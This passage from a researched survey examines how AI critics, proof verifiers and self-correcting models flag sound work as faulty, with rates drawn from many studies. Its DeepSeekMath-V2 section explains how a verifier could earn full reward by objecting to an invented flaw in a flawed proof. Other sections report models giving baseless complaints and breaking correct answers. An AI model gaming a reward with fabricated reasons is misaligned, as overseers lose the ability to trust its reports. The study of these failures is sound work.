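This is good evidence against the idea that language models find fault with everything. But Chen and colleagues asked the models only to answer the request, not to look for faults, which is probably part of why they didn't find fault more often. Detection also depended heavily on the kind of fault. In the full benchmark, the models detected 77% of the requests that relied on information missing from the catalog, but only 10% of those that left out something essential.

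Models that have to give a verdict sometimes reject correct work, and the measured rates can differ widely between models. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models rejected correct programs over imagined runtime errors, boundary conditions that were right, or rounding that the requirements did not mention. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 70B called 47% of correct database queries defective and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, while OpenAI's o3-mini rejected none. These differences were not statistically significant, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

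The false-alarm rate also depends on the criterion. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a model reviewed engineering requirements. It raised no false alarms when judging whether a requirement was correct, but its median false-alarm rate was 67% when judging conformance.

### One set of reports, several rates

The same false alarms can look rare or common depending on the choice of denominator. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one model labels images or short texts and a critic estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then review the labels the critic rates most likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues identified the labeling model's own mistakes by comparing its labels with the human labels in standard datasets.

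The critics' reported false alarms made up roughly 5% to 15% of each dataset, although the figure works out at 21% for GPT-4o checking its own labels on a set of ironic and sincere tweets. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms about its own labels. That is 5.6% of all the labels and 6.3% of the correct ones, but about 49% of the labels it flagged. On a collection of car photographs, false alarms made up 7% of the dataset and about 76% of the flags.

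Lin and colleagues had the critic flag exactly as many labels as were wrong, so every false alarm took the place of a real error. The high share of false alarms therefore shows that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranked the labels poorly, but it does not show how often the model would have flagged a label if it could have flagged none.

The number of problems counted in a review of a paper depends on whether tentative remarks are included. Zubeldia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 leave them out and pick only the definite problems from each review. A reviewer that hedged its false claims would therefore get a better score than one that stated them plainly.

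A reviewer can raise fewer false flags while a larger share of its flags are false. On the clean machine learning papers, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9. They also reduced its total flags from 131 to 69, mainly by cutting general remarks, which are rarely wrong. The share of flags that were false therefore rose from 9.2% to 13.0%, although the average author would have received 0.6 false flags instead of 0.8.

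### Clean copies with real errors

A "clean" copy has no planted errors, but it may still contain others. If Zubeldia and colleagues had assumed that their astrophysics preprints were sound, they would have counted all 106 of Skepthical's flags as false alarms instead of 3.

Work with no planted errors can still contain mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. They examined 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%), most of them minor. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a program that checked each step flagged 9 of 587 unaltered AI agent runs that the benchmark's own grader had passed. In those 9 runs, the agent was right to order nothing but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify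 the decision.

Somebody therefore has to judge each report on a clean copy, and the judges agree less about these reports than about planted errors, as CriticGPT's raters also did. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or more on whether a review had found a planted error, but at 0.32 to 0.58 on general complaints about clean papers. One of the researchers checked the detection verdicts for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody made the same check for false alarms.

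The shares of false complaints below 10% are therefore much less certain than the detection rates. A model judge might accept a plausible but false complaint for the same reason the reviewer made it, which would make the measured share too low. The people who checked reports for Bianchi and colleagues rejected 17% of the reports, a higher share than the model judges rejected for most reviewers, though the papers and systems differed.

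The detection rates may also be misleading, because planted errors may not resemble natural ones. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting information. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Many of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted create a contradiction, such as 140 galaxies in the abstract and 14 in a table. A mistaken assumption that runs through a whole paper may create no such contradiction, so critics may well find a smaller share of natural errors than these tests suggest.

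## Proof verifiers that give false reasons for correct verdicts

Testing a critic on clean copies reveals false alarms about sound work, but not false complaints about flawed work, where the critic's overall verdict is right. Mathematical proofs make this fault easier to isolate because experts can usually settle whether a proof is valid, and can separately check the step that a complaint points to. They may find that a verifier has rejected a flawed proof over a step with nothing wrong in it.

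A proof verifier can easily reach a correct verdict for a false reason because there are few possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with definite answers, models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning, which the paper attributes to the large number of possible answers. When models had to say which of two responses was better, however, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. A verifier that accepts or rejects proofs also has only two options, so when a proof is flawed, any objection, even a false one, leads to the correct verdict.

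### How DeepSeekMath-V2 paid for invented flaws

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this fault arose while they trained a verifier at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had a DeepSeek model write and refine solutions. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof got 0. The verifier read each proof, summarized the problems it found and gave a score of its own. Its reward was

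*R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the experts' score. A format reward checked only that the response contained a summary and a score.

The content of the summary doesn't affect this reward. Suppose the fourth step of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the experts score the proof 0. A verifier that reports the division and scores the proof 0 earns the full reward of 1. A verifier that objects to a correct second step and scores the proof 0 also earns 1. But a verifier that finds the division, considers it minor and scores the proof 0.5 earns only 0.5. The loophole concerns flawed proofs, since the formula does discourage inventing errors in valid ones, where any score below 1 reduces the reward.

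To discourage verifiers from giving false reasons for correct verdicts, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-critic, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, much as contractors had rated CriticGPT's critiques, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the defects it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or the score it gives the proof doesn't fit the defects. An analysis that reports no defects counts as reasonable under the rubric, even when the proof has obvious errors.

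The verifier's new reward multiplies the terms:

*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta).

The table shows both rewards for a proof that the experts scored 0.5 because of one minor gap, assuming the format is correct and the meta-verifier grades accurately.

| Verifier's report | Verifier's score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The real gap and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
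| Only an invented gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| No problems | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The verifier now receives less reward for inventing a gap than for overlooking the real one. Only the score term penalizes missed gaps, so a high grade from the meta-verifier doesn't mean the analysis was thorough.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The only possible grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the share of analyses that fell short of full marks dropped from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and training had pushed the verifier toward analyses that the meta-verifier graded highly. Part of the gain may therefore come from analyses with invented flaws that the meta-verifier failed to recognize. Expert grades for the same analyses would have settled the question, but Shao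 and colleagues do not report any.

Other researchers have changed the rewards of general-purpose judges in similar ways. In *R-Align* (2026), a judge earns a reward only if its verdict is correct and a meta-judge accepts its reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons match those people gave.

Kong and colleagues tested whether rewarding sound reasons also improves the verdicts. They trained one open model with a reward for verdicts alone and again with a reward for both verdicts and reasons, then scored only the verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. The share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 51.6% before training to 67.3% with the first reward and 72.1% with the second, though with so few proofs the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Both versions also rejected more valid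 proofs, raising the false-alarm rate from 24% to about 34%. It fell to 19% only after Kong and colleagues added to the training data proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections.

### Labels without human graders

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and they used the meta-verifier to label new proofs automatically:

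1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem several times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these checks confirm its findings.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof receives 1.
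4. The program discards any remaining proof or sends it to an expert.

Majority voting helps most when the checks make independent mistakes. If each check has a 20% chance of confirming an invented flaw, at least three out of five independent checks will confirm it only about 6% of the time. But the checks all come from one model, so a plausible invented flaw may mislead most of them at once. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure for the agreement.

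### How AdvancedMathBench scores the reasons

Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier an answer key, which DeepSeek's lacked. Their benchmark, AdvancedMathBench, includes 888 AI-written proofs for testing verifiers. For each flawed proof, experts recorded the first fatal error and any repairable errors before it, and explained what was wrong. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared each verifier's report with these notes. Its assessments of the reports matched experts' assessments 96.7% of the time.

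A complaint counts as false if it concerns a step the experts did not mark, gives a materially different reason from theirs, or makes a claim that the text of the proof does not support. The experts did not have to annotate anything after the first fatal error, so a complaint about a later step counts as false only if the text does not support it.

However, Kong and colleagues do not publish a separate count of false complaints. They include them in a grade for the whole report:

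- 1 for a correct verdict with all the relevant errors and no material false complaint.
- 0.75 for a report that finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few minor false complaints.
- 0.5 for a correct rejection whose reasons match the experts' poorly.
- 0 for a wrong verdict.

A verifier that rejects a flawed proof for an entirely invented reason therefore still gets half the credit.

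GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but scored 55.1% when its reasons were also graded. Claude Opus 4.8 fell less, from 37.9% to 35.0%. Since a correct rejection can lose at most half a point, at least half of GPT-5.5's correct rejections fell short of full marks, compared with at least 15% of Claude's. A report can also lose marks for overlooking a lesser error, so these figures don't measure how often the reasons were false. But GPT-5.5's strictness may explain part of the difference, because the kind of nitpick that makes it reject a valid proof can also make it reject an invalid one, which counts as a correct verdict.

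A small test in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* scores verifiers on their individual complaints. It uses 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, 13 of them flawed, in which referees had described 24 errors. A verifier gets credit for a complaint only if it matches one of the referees'. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.54, so about a quarter of its complaints matched no error the referees had found.

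In another of the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 rewrote each proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked them one at a time. Recall rose to 0.66, and precision barely changed, at 0.77. With only 24 known errors, these precision figures correspond to four or five unmatched reports, and GPT-5.5 itself decided which reports matched.

### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

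A correct critic can also appear wrong, especially if researchers assume that every solution with a correct answer is sound. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, examined 195 difficult problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered correctly at least once in 16 tries. For each problem, they chose one solution that ended in the correct number and one that did not. GPT-5.4, without access to the correct answer, then judged each solution separately on whether the given facts supported its reasoning.

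GPT-5.4 refuted all 195 solutions with wrong answers. Of the 195 with correct answers, it refuted 181, supported 12 and was uncertain about two. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts on the correct-answer solutions and agreed with every one, so the 93% refutation rate on these solutions can't be treated as a false-alarm rate. Many of the refuted solutions had made unjustified assumptions, such as that two lines were parallel, or had applied a theorem without checking its conditions.

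The human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they checked all 12 supported solutions and only eight of the refuted ones. Yue and Qu calculate that the true rate of agreement could be as low as 83.9%, and the same method gives a lower limit of about 68% for the eight refutations alone. The reviewers also checked only the verdicts, not whether GPT-5.4 had identified the right step, so some of the correct refutations may rest on false reasons.

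About 12% of the refutations depended on facts that the text left open, such as the order of arcs on a circle. The original diagram might have settled these facts, but GPT-5.4 received only a text description. These refutations are better treated as contested claims than as real errors or false alarms.

Yue and Qu's 93% figure is limited evidence about solutions in general. They used a weak model on problems that a specialized geometry solver mostly couldn't solve, and 16 tries gave the model many chances to reach the right number through a lucky mistake. These conditions may explain why their result seems to conflict with the finding on MATH-500, where correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. Their result does show that a correct answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning when a model is working beyond its ability.

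GPT-5.4 was less reliable when it was given a proposed answer without the reasoning. In a separate test of this kind, about a fifth of the answers it refuted with high confidence were correct. These refutations were false alarms because GPT-5.4 was judging only the answers.

Expert labels can be mistaken too. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that checks a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejects the proof as soon as one check finds an error. They reviewed a sample of the olympiad proofs that human graders had given full marks but the method had rejected.

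| Verifier | Rejections reviewed | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor error | Baseless complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of the stronger models' apparent false alarms identified a real problem, while nearly all of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, were baseless. An apparent false alarm from a strong verifier is therefore worth checking before counting it as an error. But Huang and colleagues classified these cases themselves while arguing for their own method, and whether a gap is serious or minor is partly a matter of judgment. In the test by Kong and colleagues, almost all of GPT-5.5's false alarms occurred because it was too strict.

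### Tolerating mistakes by repeating the check

A system can also work with a verifier known to be fallible. Huang and Yang (2025) built such a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and described it in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. It solved five of the six 2025 problems, whether it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5.

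1. The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it.
2. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification.
3. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes complaints that it considers mistaken.
4. The model revises the solution. If it disagrees with a complaint, it can rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
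5. The system repeats the verification and revision. It accepts a solution only after five clean checks, and gives up if serious problems persist.

A verifier that misses an error in one round may catch it in the next, and a false alarm often leads only to a clearer rewrite. Requiring five clean checks makes a bad proof much less likely to pass, but it also delays good ones. Suppose a verifier misses a certain fatal flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a certain sound proof 10% of the time. If its checks are independent, the flawed proof passes all five 0.2% of the time, and the sound one passes 59% of the time.

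Huang and Yang write that they have no quantitative results on the verifier, only impressions from long use. In their experience, it seldom misses critical errors. The errors it labels critical are not always critical, but they almost always call for some revision. It also sometimes marks steps as needing justification when mathematicians would consider them obvious. The pipeline's success doesn't show that the verifier makes few mistakes, because the pipeline repeats its checks to compensate for them.

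Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured the error rates of a similar system, which Nvidia entered in the 2026 olympiad. It reached the gold-medal threshold with 30 of 42 points. Two models each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. The researchers compared this rule with more lenient rules on a test set of 300 proofs, selected to include many difficult ones.

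| Full marks required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Moshkov and colleagues chose the strictest rule because accepting a bad proof ends the search for a better one, while a good proof that the system rejects stays in the pool. The system can still refine that proof, or submit it if nothing passes.

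Repeated checking did not remove errors that the models shared. One proof passed all 16 checks, and eight more by a third model, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. The labels in this test are also uncertain because they come from a jury of three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the olympiad, both this jury and the system's own verifiers scored the system's solutions to Problems 3 and 6 about two points higher in total than the official graders did. Some of the proofs that the jury labeled correct and the strict rule rejected may therefore have been wrong.

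## Answers compared before and after correction

When a verifier wrongly rejects a sound proof, the proof gets worse only if someone then changes it. To measure that damage, researchers score a set of answers, have them revised using a critic's comments, and score them again. Often the same model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it without new information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction.

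### Four transitions and one formula

After correction, a correct answer can stay correct or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become correct or stay wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, which tested 29 open models, counts these four outcomes for two of Meta's Llama models. The smaller model's counts are from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the larger model's are from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

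| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, stayed correct | 186 | 2,762 |
| Correct, became wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, became correct | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Harm rate | 19.1% (44 of 230) | 5.4% (159 of 2,921) |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% (381 of 1,089) | 35.0% (122 of 349) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The harm rate *h* is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after correction, and the recovery rate *r* is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Both models had the same recovery rate, and the smaller model's harm rate was more than three times the larger one's. But the smaller model's accuracy rose a great deal and the larger one's fell slightly, because the smaller model started at 17% accuracy and the larger one at 89%.

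Let *a* be the initial accuracy. Revision spoils a share *h* of the correct answers, which costs *ah* of all answers. It repairs a share *r* of the other 1 − *a*, which adds (1 − *a*)*r*. So

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

Suppose *h* is 5% and *r* is 40%. A model that starts at 60% gains 16 points from repairs and loses 3 to damage, so it ends 13 points higher. A model that starts at 90% gains 4 points and loses 4.5, so it ends half a point lower. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even harm rate:

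*h* = *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

If a critic corrects 40% of wrong answers (the recovery rate) and initial accuracy is 60%, revision raises overall accuracy as long as the critic spoils fewer than 26.7% of correct answers (the harm rate). The limit on the harm rate falls to 4.4% at 90% initial accuracy and to 0.4%, or about one correct answer in 250, at 99%.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek-Chat solved 470 of 500 harder GSM8K problems and repaired 5 of its 30 wrong solutions when asked to check them. Spoiling just 5 of the correct solutions would have erased that gain. GPT-3.5 solved 332 and repaired 45 of its 168 wrong solutions, so it could have spoiled up to 45 correct ones without a net loss. Li asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so it is unknown how often they would have spoiled correct ones.

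Li also argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix, because DeepSeek repaired 17% of its errors while GPT-3.5 repaired 27%. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, more accurate models have fewer errors to fix and are less likely to fix each one.

The formula describes the results of one round of correction and doesn't predict results on other questions, because *h* and *r* vary between sets of questions. The scores also cover only final answers, so a revision that keeps the right answer but ruins the reasoning counts as harmless.

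Not every recovery comes from good criticism. Llama 3.1 8B's initial score of 17% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems, given that the older GPT-3.5 got 66% on Li's harder selection. In another run from the study of 29 models, 650 of 1,319 first attempts hit a length limit before the model had finished reasoning. A second pass gives the model more room to reason, so it might have reached the right answer without any critique.

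### When models review their own reasoning

In 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models asked to reconsider their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. Some earlier successes had relied on telling the model which answers were wrong. This removes the risk of spoiling correct answers, because only wrong answers are revised and *h* is therefore zero.

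*MatSciBench* shows the same problem in newer models. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick each answered 1,025 college-level questions in materials science, then looked for problems in the answers and revised them. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, lowering overall accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The published accuracies imply that about 67% of the initial answers were correct, and that revision made about 10% of those wrong (the harm rate) and corrected about 14% of the rest (the recovery rate). At that recovery rate, a harm rate of about 7% would have left accuracy unchanged.

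Of the harmful revisions, 69.6% came from false criticism of a correct answer, 8.7% from needless changes to rounding, and 6.9% from new calculation errors. The models also missed many of their real mistakes. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried to make revision more precise in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They had eight open models write their reasoning one step at a time on problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model then judged its own answer. If it rejected the answer, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it.

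When the models checked their answers once, they caught 68.3% of the wrong ones but also rejected 33.1% of the correct ones. Samanta and colleagues say revision broke 10.9% of the initially correct answers and fixed 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. If so, revision hurts any model that starts above about 36% accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they subtract such figures from each other as if both were shares of all answers, which would mean a loss of 4.7 percentage points in accuracy.

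More checks did not solve the problem. When one objection in nine checks was enough to trigger a revision, the models broke 21.4% and fixed 8.1%. When a revision required objections in all nine, they broke 6.0% and fixed 3.5%. The stricter rule reduced the amount of revision, but the models still broke more than they fixed.

The method fixed more answers than it broke once Samanta and colleagues restored the first answer in two kinds of doubtful case. In the first, the model rejected its answer but couldn't find a faulty step, and revision had broken 51.3% of answers and fixed 2.0%. In the second, the model was still rejecting its answer when it ran out of attempts, and revision had broken 77.4% and fixed 5.4%. It seems that a critic that rejects an answer without finding the error is usually wrong.

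The models were much better at correcting wrong answers than at finding them. When a program identified the wrong answers for them, their accuracy rose by 20% to 40%.

### Tasks on which self-correction helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report mostly gains. They chose tasks where they expected a second look to help. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge.

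On SAT, all five models improved, and revision made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of all items. On the other two benchmarks, it did so on up to 13.25%. These percentages include items that were already wrong before revision, so they understate how often revision makes correct answers wrong when few answers were correct to begin with. The rates below are calculated from the published transitions.

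| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 35% | 6% | 50% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 0% | 74% | +18.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39% | 8% | 11% | +3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11% | 77% | 12% | +2.5 |

On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a larger share of its errors than DeepSeek V3.1, but its overall result was slightly worse because it changed more than a third of its correct answers to wrong ones. Comparing only recovery rates would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

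On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 22 correct answers out of 200 before correction and 27 after, a difference that is not statistically significant. It kept only 5 of its original 22 correct answers and gained 22 new ones from the 178 it had gotten wrong.

Much of this gain may come from guessing. If a model replaced every answer with a fresh guess that had a probability *g* of being right, its harm rate would be 1 − *g*, its recovery rate would be *g*, and its accuracy would change by *g* − *a*, where *a* is its accuracy before correction. A model whose first answers happened to score below *g* would therefore appear to correct itself. Some of the other gains on HLE are statistically significant, but three of the other four models had harm rates above 50%.

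Gains from revision seem to depend more on how easily a model can check an answer than on how accurate the answer was at first. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy answers are to verify in each of 23 BBEH tasks. Tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more from revision (rank correlation 0.65). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points on average, while movie recommendations lost 4.3.

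Initial accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain across these tasks. This is consistent with the formula, because *h* and *r* also differed from task to task. Low initial accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that revision will help.

A model that starts out fairly accurate can also improve without consulting outside sources. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was right, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always gave its most probable answer, so the gain did not come from random variation between tries.

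Gemma caught only 32% of its errors (its recall), but it rarely rejected correct answers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The models that Samanta and colleagues tested with a single check had more than twice Gemma's recall but still did more harm than good, because they rejected a third of their correct answers. The questions and procedures differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference in false alarms is large enough to explain much of the difference in results.

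### Letting the first answer stand

The instruction to revise can itself cause errors. In the study of 29 open models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The study also gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but least with a neutral one to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Forceful encouragement to switch caused more new errors than new corrections.

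A model can also be too reluctant to change its answers. When OLMo 3 7B reviewed its GSM8K answers under a rule that kept the original by default, it scored 533 correct out of 1,319 both before and after. Its harm and recovery rates were both zero, so the second pass used computing time without spoiling any correct answers or fixing any wrong ones.

In a study by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the word game Codenames, giving one-word clues to a partner. When it reviewed its clues, it replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues, but its score rose. Frequent revision is a warning sign, but whether it does harm depends on the quality of the replacements.

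Another approach is to decide for each answer whether to revise it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* trained small classifiers to make this decision from the first response alone, using signals such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. On Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% when the classifier chose.

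These results are exploratory. The surviving records do not show for every model that the classifier was tested on different questions from those used to fit it. If the questions overlapped, the 86.0% figure could be too high.

It is also hard to predict which revisions will succeed. Kumaran and colleagues tried to distinguish successful from failed revisions among wrong answers that Gemma had changed. The model's stated confidence and similar signals were no better than guessing. A classifier using the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 61, where guessing scores 50. So the model's internal activity contains some information about whether it can repair an error, but not enough to make selective revision reliable.

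### Edits to error-free text

The same tendency takes a different form in proofreading, where a critic can change a text many times without making any statement false. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, tested models on Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Some paragraphs contained no errors and so needed no edits. The table shows how many edits the models made per 100 characters of this error-free text.

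| Model | Prompt only | Search, then correct | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

In the search design, the model writes up to three queries, reads the results and corrects the whole paragraph at once. The agent lists the places that need checking, then works through them, searching where necessary. A tool rejects any edit whose target text does not appear exactly once. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent made about 64% fewer edits than the search design, which for a paragraph of average length means about two unnecessary edits instead of about five.

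The 64% figure depends heavily on the model and the comparison. Compared with the same model given a plain prompt, DeepSeek's agent made only about 15% fewer edits, and Qwen's made more than twice as many. Kai and colleagues credit the agent's initial list with filtering out matters of taste, but the same procedure brought Qwen little benefit.

A critic that makes fewer unnecessary edits may also correct fewer real errors. On the full benchmark, GLM's agent, which made the fewest unnecessary edits, corrected 59.2% of the real errors, compared with 68.9% for GLM's search design. DeepSeek's agent corrected slightly more than DeepSeek's search design, 70.5% compared with 66.3%.

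Many of the edits to error-free text were changes of style that the models justified as "more formal" or "more standard". These are closer to nitpicks than to false corrections, so the edit rate doesn't measure harm. But in text with few errors, unnecessary edits can outnumber the real errors. When Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on professional writing and checked the suggestions by hand, each product found on average about 4 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters. At the rates in the table, even GLM's agent would make about 15 unnecessary edits in the same amount of error-free text. The products surely missed some errors, so the true ratio of unnecessary edits to errors may be lower.

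### Corrections that lose true facts

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for correcting long factual answers. The system splits an answer into single claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and estimates how likely each is to be true. A language model then rewrites the answer, using the evidence to correct false claims and removing those the system could not verify.

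The main score is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. In tests on explanations of everyday questions, the system raised precision from 70% to 93% with the Mixtral model. Precision doesn't measure whether the system also removed true claims. If an answer contains seven true claims and three false ones, deleting the three false claims and two of the true ones raises precision from 70% to 100%.

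Two smaller tests measure damage to correct facts. In one, the system received 100 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and another that contradicted it. A separate model judged the output equivalent to the original claim in 87% of cases when the system used Mixtral, 78% with IBM's Granite and 60% with Llama 3.3 70B. The system thus altered 13% to 40% of the true claims, but some altered claims may still be true, so these figures are better read as upper limits on the harm rate. The misleading passages also made the test harder than ordinary fact-checking.

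In the other test, people compared answers with their corrections in 30 tasks. They judged that the system had corrected 67.4% of the false facts, but had preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones and failed to preserve 27.7%. The remaining correct facts were partly preserved or impossible to judge. An average answer had 4.4 correct facts and 2.3 incorrect ones, so the system fixed roughly 1.6 facts per answer and failed to preserve about 1.2. Some of the facts that were not preserved may have been left out rather than replaced with false ones, which is usually less serious but still a problem for readers who needed them.

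In these experiments, the precision of short biographies fell when gpt-oss-120b corrected them from memory but rose substantially when it used retrieved web pages. The scoring also relied on web searches, which favors corrections based on the same kind of source, but that alone is unlikely to explain a change from a clear loss to a clear gain.

Evidence helped less when the original answers were already good. On history questions, where on average over 89% of the facts were already supported, most of the competing correction methods lowered precision, including some that used web searches. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that their own system kept precision steady or raised it slightly. However, their system accepts a revision only if its own fact assessor gives the new version a higher score, and the same assessor produced the reported results. The measured precision was therefore unlikely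 to fall, even if some of the corrections were wrong.

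## Audits of human fact-checkers and human correctors

Researchers usually decide whether an AI critic is right by comparing its judgments with people's, so people's mistakes affect the error rates researchers measure. Like AI critics, human fact-checkers can flag true statements as false and miss false ones.

Most audits of fact-checkers do not count wrong verdicts, because that would require knowing the right answers. They measure how often two fact-checkers give the same verdict, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If two people give opposite verdicts on a statement that is either true or false, one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 10% of such statements, their error rates must average at least 5%. The average could be much higher, because both may be wrong about the statements on which they agree.

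### Cohen's kappa

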